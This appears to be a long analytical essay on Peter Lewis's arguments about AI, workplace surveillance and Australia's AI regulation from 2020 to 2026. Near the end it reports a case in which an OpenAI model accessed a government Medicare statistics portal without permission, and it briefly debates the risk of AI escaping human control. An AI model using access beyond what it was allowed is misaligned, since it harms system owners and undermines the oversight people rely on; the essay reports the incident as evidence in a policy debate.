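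Lewis had a stronger case about the state's surveillance law, which requires an employer to get a magistrate's approval for covert monitoring but mostly just to give notice of overt monitoring. He argued that this distinction had collapsed because everyone now assumes they are being watched, and that a worker who has to tick a box to get a job has not meaningfully consented. He wanted to return to an assumption of privacy, with monitoring allowed only for good reason and never of union communications. He overstated the old law, though, when he recalled that an employer once needed a magistrate's certificate to film staff routinely. The 1998 law required one only for filming them in secret.

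Andrejevic described a harder problem. A company that screened job applications for call centres found that the best predictor of a good employee was the web browser used to apply. Software can learn this pattern from anonymous data without harming anyone's privacy, but the next applicant may lose a job because of it, and no one can give a sensible reason. The right to see your own data, which was the Centre's first request, would not help that applicant, though a right to an explanation or a rule against using factors unrelated to the work might.

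Shayne Mallard, a Liberal member who had run hospitality businesses, argued the employers' side. He said that monitoring catches embezzlement and that a face scan at the start of a shift stops people from signing in for absent friends. The same software can warn an employer that someone has worked too many hours. Lewis replied that a business needing that much surveillance probably had deeper cultural problems. That was a weak answer to Mallard's examples, and Lewis soon agreed that clocking on with a face scan was not the biggest issue and asked what happened to the data afterwards. Walsh was more willing to acknowledge the benefits, such as cameras that warn people who get too close to dangerous machinery.

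The acting chair, Adam Searle, who had worked with Lewis in Shaw's office, asked whether the state should license or test technology before companies released it to the public. This was very close to the Technology Impact Statement, but Lewis did not use the question to argue for one. He said the Centre was not "anti-tech" and that the best approach was to begin by applying existing law to new products, although two years earlier he had wanted AI treated like a medicine.

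The committee finished its inquiry in November 2022. The larger change in state law came in February 2026, through workplace safety law rather than privacy law. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act requires businesses to make sure that software that allocates work does not endanger workers' health and safety. Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin surveillance technologies in the workplace* explains that the law covers algorithms, AI and online platforms, and recognises that software for monitoring performance can itself be a hazard. The Act also lets union officials with safety permits inspect these systems when they suspect a breach. Lewis had suggested something similar at the hearing, when he asked whether union rights to enter a workplace and check the wage books should extend to data. There is no evidence that his testimony led to the provision, and unions had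 their own reasons to want it.

The Act doesn't give workers a share in the value of their data or restore the assumption of privacy. The Human Technology Institute (2026) was still arguing for surveillance reform in March. By then, the tools on sale in Australia ranged from email trackers to wearable devices that read brain activity. At the federal level, a parliamentary committee has proposed rules much closer to those the Centre wanted in 2020. The Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* recommends that employers disclose their use of AI and automated decisions, that the law provide a right to an explanation, and that no system make a final decision without human oversight.

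### Generative AI

The Centre made its last major statement on AI in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, while the federal government was consulting on "safe and responsible AI". *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability* (Guiao, 2023) made five recommendations. Some leave much more work than others for whoever drafts the law.

The first, that companies disclose which datasets they train on and where they got them, is nearly ready to legislate because it specifies who must act and what they must reveal. A drafter would still have to settle the level of detail and the penalty, but the European Union has since shown that this is possible with its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

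Guiao also wanted the Privacy Act to cover AI explicitly. This proposal has the advantage of naming a statute that the government was already reviewing, but it is less clear what the change would do, since the Act already applies to personal information whatever software handles it. The principles he lists matter more. Purpose limitation would restrict developers considerably, since in his example someone who opens a Gmail account doesn't expect Google to train AI on their emails. Data minimisation would restrict them less, because he defines it as using only the data a product needs to work effectively, and developers can say that their models work better with more. Parliament has since made a narrower change, which requires organisations from 10 December 2026 to state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people.

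The submission is much vaguer on payment for creators. The summary calls for compensation for copyright holders and the "owners of any data" used in training, which could include anyone who has posted online. The body asks for an investigation into what companies have taken, and then for "some form of licensing or compensation" to news publishers. Guiao doesn't say who would set the price or whether an author could refuse. But he insists that payment should not depend on which companies volunteer to make deals, a sensible lesson from the News Media Bargaining Code.

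Guiao's fourth recommendation was for a "system of accountability" over AI research and training bodies that technology companies fund. His example is the National AI Centre, then part of the national science agency, CSIRO. He describes it as belonging to a A$1 billion Google initiative, which overstates Google's role. The federal government set it up with public money, and Google was one of its partners. It is still fair to question whether a company should help promote standards for its own industry, as the Centre for Responsible Technology did in 2021, when Google announced the investment. But Guiao doesn't say how much funding would trigger a review or who would carry it out. As written, the rule could apply to Digital Rights Watch, the Centre's own partner, because it received a donation from Google. A requirement to publish such funding would be easy to draft and would achieve much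 of what he wanted.

Last, he asked the government to draw up a register of AI risks and then place a moratorium on the most harmful uses. The choice of what to ban was left until later, but his suggested candidates were political manipulation with deepfakes, social scoring by repressive governments, and the automation of military systems and weapons. Of the three, social scoring is the easiest to define, and the European Union has banned it. "Automation on military systems" could mean anything from a drone that chooses whom to kill to a ship's defence against missiles, which has been automatic for decades. The moratorium has no stated end, unlike the pause on facial recognition, which was to last until safeguards were in place.

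The military example also fits poorly with the submission's opening, where Guiao calls predictions that AI will end life on Earth or end scarcity "little more than hype". The two passages are compatible, since an autonomous weapon can be terrible without threatening the species, but he gives no argument for the dismissal. Two months earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They could have been wrong, and some of the company executives who signed with them had products to sell. But a government is supposed to use a risk register to weigh such claims, and Guiao dismissed the largest of them before the register existed.

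He also left out the Centre's best material. The submission never mentions Robodebt, although the royal commission published its findings on the scheme that same month. Nor did he ask for a Technology Impact Statement or a named human behind each automated decision.

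## What has Peter Lewis argued about AI in Guardian Australia?

While he ran the Centre, Lewis wanted to repair technology rather than hold it back. In the subtitle of his 2020 book *Webtopia*, he promised to show "how to make the net work", and the Centre's rules for AI would have allowed most products once somebody had checked them. His Guardian Australia columns since mid-2025 are less hopeful. In June 2025 he thought AI could deliver its promised benefits if workers had a say in it. By April 2026 he wanted to slow it down, though the measures he asked for had hardly changed.

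### Learning from the Luddites

In *How Can Australians Ensure AI Delivers on Its Hype?*, Lewis (2025) defended the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. People now use the name for anyone who dislikes technology. Drawing on Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine*, he wrote that the workers turned to sabotage only after factory owners replaced skilled, well-paid jobs with machines and refused to share the gains. The government sent in troops, and executed many of the rebels or transported them to Australia. Lewis concluded that the fight was over power rather than technology, and that the same is true of AI.

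Lewis gets some of his history wrong, but the correct history supports his point that a machine can help or hurt workers depending on who controls it. He contrasts "crudely extractive" machines such as the stocking frame with the steam engine, which he credits with two centuries of prosperity. But the stocking frame was already more than 200 years old, and many of the men who smashed frames earned their living on them. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods at reduced wages. The steam engine also hurt workers, because it powered the mills that ruined the handloom weavers.

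Lewis's model was the Accord, a pact that the Hawke and Keating Labor governments made with the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) in the 1980s and 1990s. Unions held back wage claims, and in return workers got Medicare (public health insurance) and universal retirement savings. Lewis wanted workers to have a right to guide how employers use AI, and the power to set and enforce limits as it develops. He thought this would also make the country richer, because people who use a tool help its makers improve it, and do so more willingly when they share the benefits.

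The fall in union membership weakens this comparison. Nearly half of Australian employees belonged to a union when the Accord began, and only about one in eight does now. The ACTU could offer wage restraint in 1983 because it could deliver it. It has much less to offer in negotiations over AI, and Lewis doesn't explain what would make up for that.

Lewis's case for giving workers a say is stronger. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, recounts a union's complaint about a supermarket worker of 30 years' experience who received a written warning, and then a final one, after an AI system flagged scanning errors at the checkout. The employer did not tell the worker what error rate was acceptable or how the alerts were verified. This is only the union's account, but a right to be consulted before the employer introduced the system would have given the union a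 chance to ask about both.

Lewis was much more dismissive of the danger that AI might escape human control. He described it as the risk of "a sentient mind controlling the world", and said that AI companies like to discuss it because it makes their machines look powerful and places the harms in the future. The companies could have those motives and still be right about the risk. An AI also doesn't have to be sentient to do something its makers never wanted.

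### The A$115 billion promise

Less than three weeks later, Lewis criticised OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over its "economic blueprint" for Australia. In The Guardian's *As we race headlong into our glorious AI-powered future* (2025), he objected most to a company setting the national agenda at all. He accepted OpenAI's comparison of AI with electricity, but asked whether anyone would let a power company write the rules on electrical safety. He suggested small, purpose-built models instead, which would use less energy and replace fewer people.

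He also attacked the blueprint's estimate of A$115 billion in productivity gains. He wrote that OpenAI had based it on hours saved at work and deducted nothing for lost jobs. This is a fair objection, since a saved hour is worth something only if somebody uses it well, but we can't tell from it how big the gain would be.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made its own estimate that year. Its *Regulating AI the right way* puts the benefit at A$116 billion over the next decade, or about A$4,300 a person, and calls this relatively conservative. OpenAI's similar total was for 2030 alone, so the Commission expects about a tenth as much per year, or A$430 for each Australian. That average doesn't show who would get the money, which is Lewis's main question.

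In December Lewis was still complaining that the government relied on "industry-funded modelling". The Commission's estimate would have supported his case better, because a gain of A$430 a year per person is worth having but hardly justifies skipping safety checks. The Commission could be wrong, and if AI turns out to be far more capable than it assumed, both the gains and the job losses would be larger.

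Lewis is less sceptical of company forecasts when they are grim. In June, and again the following April, he cited the prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Lewis can't easily argue that Amodei should be trusted for admitting something that seems to hurt his company, because Lewis had just argued that AI companies exaggerate dangers to advertise their products. So far the labour market doesn't fit the prediction, though the losses may still come. Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, cited government research that found high graduate employment and growth in software jobs.

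He also overstated the research on how chatbots affect thinking. An MIT study recorded the brain activity of 54 people and found less of it in those who used ChatGPT to write essays. In June Lewis wrote that such use "can harm" critical thinking. His later claims went further than a study of essay-writing can support. By July he was linking language models to "cognitive decline", and in December he said that heavy use seemed to be making people dumber.

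### The National AI Plan as magical thinking

For a while Labor seemed likely to pass the kind of law Lewis wanted. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Lewis's new base, Per Capita, asked for an AI Act and an AI Commissioner. A Senate committee also recommended a single Act that November. But the government put off a decision until after the 2025 election. Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, then lost his job in a factional deal, and the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause his guardrails plan.

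Its reasoning deserves more attention than Lewis gave it. The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* sets out the questions a government should ask about any use of AI:

- Does it raise the risk of serious harm above what would happen without it?
- Who is in a position to reduce that risk?
- Does existing law deal with it, or could it do so with amendments or better enforcement?

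If a new law is still necessary, the Commission would first try one that applies to any technology. Robodebt, which didn't use AI, is a good argument for this approach. The drawback is that somebody has to look for the gaps, and people can be harmed in the meantime. The Commission accepts that regulators would need money and skilled staff, and it wants government to strengthen the rules where necessary.

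The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 was much closer to the Commission's view than to Husic's. It dropped the mandatory guardrails, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* instead promised to update existing laws and introduce "targeted laws where needed".

Lewis (2025) replied in *Albanese's Approach to Social Media and AI* on 10 December, the day Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 took effect. He accused the government of taking one set of toys away from children while asking the same companies for new ones. He thought the ban was shallow because it left the platforms free to exploit everyone over 16. He also complained that the AI plan relied on another "under-funded regulator". If he meant the AI Safety Institute announced in November, "regulator" overstates its role. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025)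 described a body that would assess the technology and publish research, and did not mention enforcement.

In the column's most radical passage, Lewis asks whether AI might be like nuclear energy, so dangerous that governments should permit it only for specific uses. Australia, for example, bans nuclear power stations but runs a research reactor in Sydney that makes medical isotopes. Five months earlier, Lewis had accepted the comparison with electricity, which goes into every home under safety rules.

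The comparison works best for the largest AI models, because only a few companies can build them and they need huge data centres that a government can find and inspect. It works badly once a model exists, because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied. If the developer has released it, anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Millions of Australians already use AI, so Lewis's version would mean taking a general-purpose tool away from them. He doesn't say which uses he would allow.

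It also seems inconsistent with his description of AI, in the same column, as "predictive text with a tendency to hallucinate". AI could be both overrated and harmful, since people can lose their jobs to a bad tool if their managers believe it works. But it is hard to see why predictive text would need controls like those on a reactor.

Lewis ended by wishing for the AI bubble to burst so that everyone could think soberly. A crash might slow data centre construction, but the dot-com crash of 2000 didn't stop the internet, and it left some surviving companies stronger.

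### What the polls can prove

Lewis bases many of his columns on his firm's Guardian Essential poll, and he treats public worry about AI as a reason to regulate it. Many Australians do worry about AI. Lyons-Jones, in *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*, reports a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, in which 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points from 2024, and 34% thought the opposite.

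The size of that majority depends heavily on how the pollster asks. The Safe AI Campaign, which wants more regulation, found in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) that only 46% thought the risks were greater. The Lowy answers add up to 98%, leaving almost nobody undecided, so the campaign's poll probably offered a middle option.

For Lewis's December column, Essential asked, "How concerned are you about each of the following potential impacts of AI?" Most people who read a list of possible harms will say they are concerned about some of them. The same poll inadvertently tested this by asking, as a Christmas joke, how concerned people were about the potential impacts of "the Santa tradition on children", and Lewis reported that Santa's deceit and gluttony might be catching up with him. Concern measured this way is not enough to justify regulation.

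For the Luddite column, Essential asked how AI will mostly be used at work, and Lewis reported that most people expected cost-cutting rather than shared benefits. Employees may well be good judges of their employers, but their answer is a prediction and doesn't help anyone choose between an AI Act and an amendment to workplace law. Lewis also noted that concern had grown as more people used chatbots, but the people who worry may not be the ones using them.

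The polls are stronger evidence about politics. According to Middleton, many people in government read similar surveys, and ministers concluded that AI could not go ahead without public consent. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for AI, told her that the government would either capture the opportunities and control the risks together or fail at both. Lewis had made much the same argument about trust a year earlier.

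### Hitting the brakes

Amodei came to Canberra at the end of March 2026, signed a memorandum with the government, and spoke to politicians and experts in the Great Hall of Parliament. His interviewer there wrote in the Grattan Institute's *Utopia or dystopia* that it was confusing that he pleaded for regulation while building a "metaphorical nuclear bomb".

Lewis (2026), in *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, credited Amodei with being open about the dangers and refusing to let the Trump administration use his technology to spy on citizens or run autonomous weapons. But he rejected the idea of a "good" AI company. He said Anthropic had trained its models on the "stolen work of creators" and had settled with American authors for US$1.5 billion. The settlement was over pirated copies of books, which "stolen" describes accurately, but whether the word applies to the training is disputed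 because the judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use under American law.

Most of the column is about Lewis's own politics. He had worked in unions, parties and campaigns for three decades, assuming that society would become fairer as long as it kept moving. He now thought that progress "has always been conditional" on its direction, its speed, and who bears the burden. He also reconsidered the Hawke and Keating years, which he had held up in 2025 as a model of shared benefits. He still credited them with making the country wealthier, but wrote more about the industries they had destroyed and the workers who had drifted away from Labor's side of politics. He warned that if AI did the same on a larger scale, populists would use it as proof that the system had failed ordinary people.

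Lewis also changed what he used the Luddites to represent, from workers having a say in 2025 to "breaking machines and threatening the power structures" in 2026. He no longer asked for workers to have the right to guide the technology, which had been his central demand the year before. He praised the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wanted a moratorium on data centres, and said that the only viable course was to "slow the train down".

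Lewis had clearly changed his mind about the goal, but he still proposed guardrails and red lines as the method. Ben Oquist had asked for both at the Centre's launch in 2019, and Lewis himself had in 2025, as a way to make AI deliver. He didn't say what any of them would require or forbid, so he hadn't yet chosen rules that would achieve his new goal. A long safety test before release slows a company down, but a quick certificate that reassures customers may help it sell more.

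Charlton also worries about who gains, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that Australia should build more AI at home. He told an audience in 2026 that Australia had adopted Uber eagerly without building local rivals, so "We get the convenience. They get the wealth." Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued in his July speech that no government can "press pause", and that trying would cut Australia off from the benefits while leaving it open to risks created elsewhere.

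Albanese is right that Australia can't stop American or Chinese companies by itself. But he undercut his own point a few minutes later when he said that AI needs land and energy, which lets Australia set the terms. If Australia can set terms, it can also make companies wait. However, this leverage covers only data centres in Australia and products sold there, and Lewis has no plan for the models that companies train overseas.

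### The government changes course

On 15 July 2026, the day of that speech, Lewis called for urgent guardrails and more coherent government decision-making in *AI may be the toughest challenge Anthony Albanese faces this term* (2026). Albanese announced mandatory national standards and an Office of AI in his department to coordinate policy. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the legislation was expected in early 2027.

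The prime minister had moved closer to Lewis's views on several points. He regretted that the world had not acted on social media a decade earlier, and said AI offered a chance to do better. He also said companies must not train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, and called anything less "theft". But his standards dealt mainly with copyright and with the location, power and water use of data centres, and would not bring back Husic's guardrails for high-risk uses.

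In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into an online portal for Medicare statistics in June. A parliamentary committee on AI, set up the month before, wrote to Albanese in October with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading companies and early access to new models for security agencies. OpenAI told the committee it would support compulsory reporting of incidents like the portal breach.

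On 10 November Albanese announced a law for companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, and a regulator to enforce it. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies will have to let outsiders evaluate their models, keep the models secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they will also have to assess risks and regularly disclose their safety frameworks.

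The breach supports Lewis's distrust of voluntary promises, since the Australian public heard nothing about it for three months. But it also raises problems for some of his other arguments. A model gained access to a government system without permission, and it didn't need to be sentient to do so. This was a small example of the danger he had put "over the time horizon" in 2025. A moratorium on Australian data centres would not have prevented it. The new law even meets the Productivity Commission's test fairly well, because existing law had evidently not made OpenAI report the breach promptly.

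The November rules are aimed at companies that build frontier models. The guardrails that Labor dropped in 2025 would also have covered organisations that use AI in high-risk settings, where Lewis expected most of the harm to workers. The November rules would do little to stop a supermarket from disciplining staff based on an AI alert.

The committee's final report, released later in November, is closer to his concerns. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists more than 40 recommendations, including payment for creators whose work trains AI and penalties for companies that don't comply. The committee heard that employees often feel management has imposed AI on them, and it wants the government to encourage genuine consultation before a new system goes live. Encouragement is much weaker than the right Lewis asked for in 2025, and the government has not yet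 legislated any of the recommendations.
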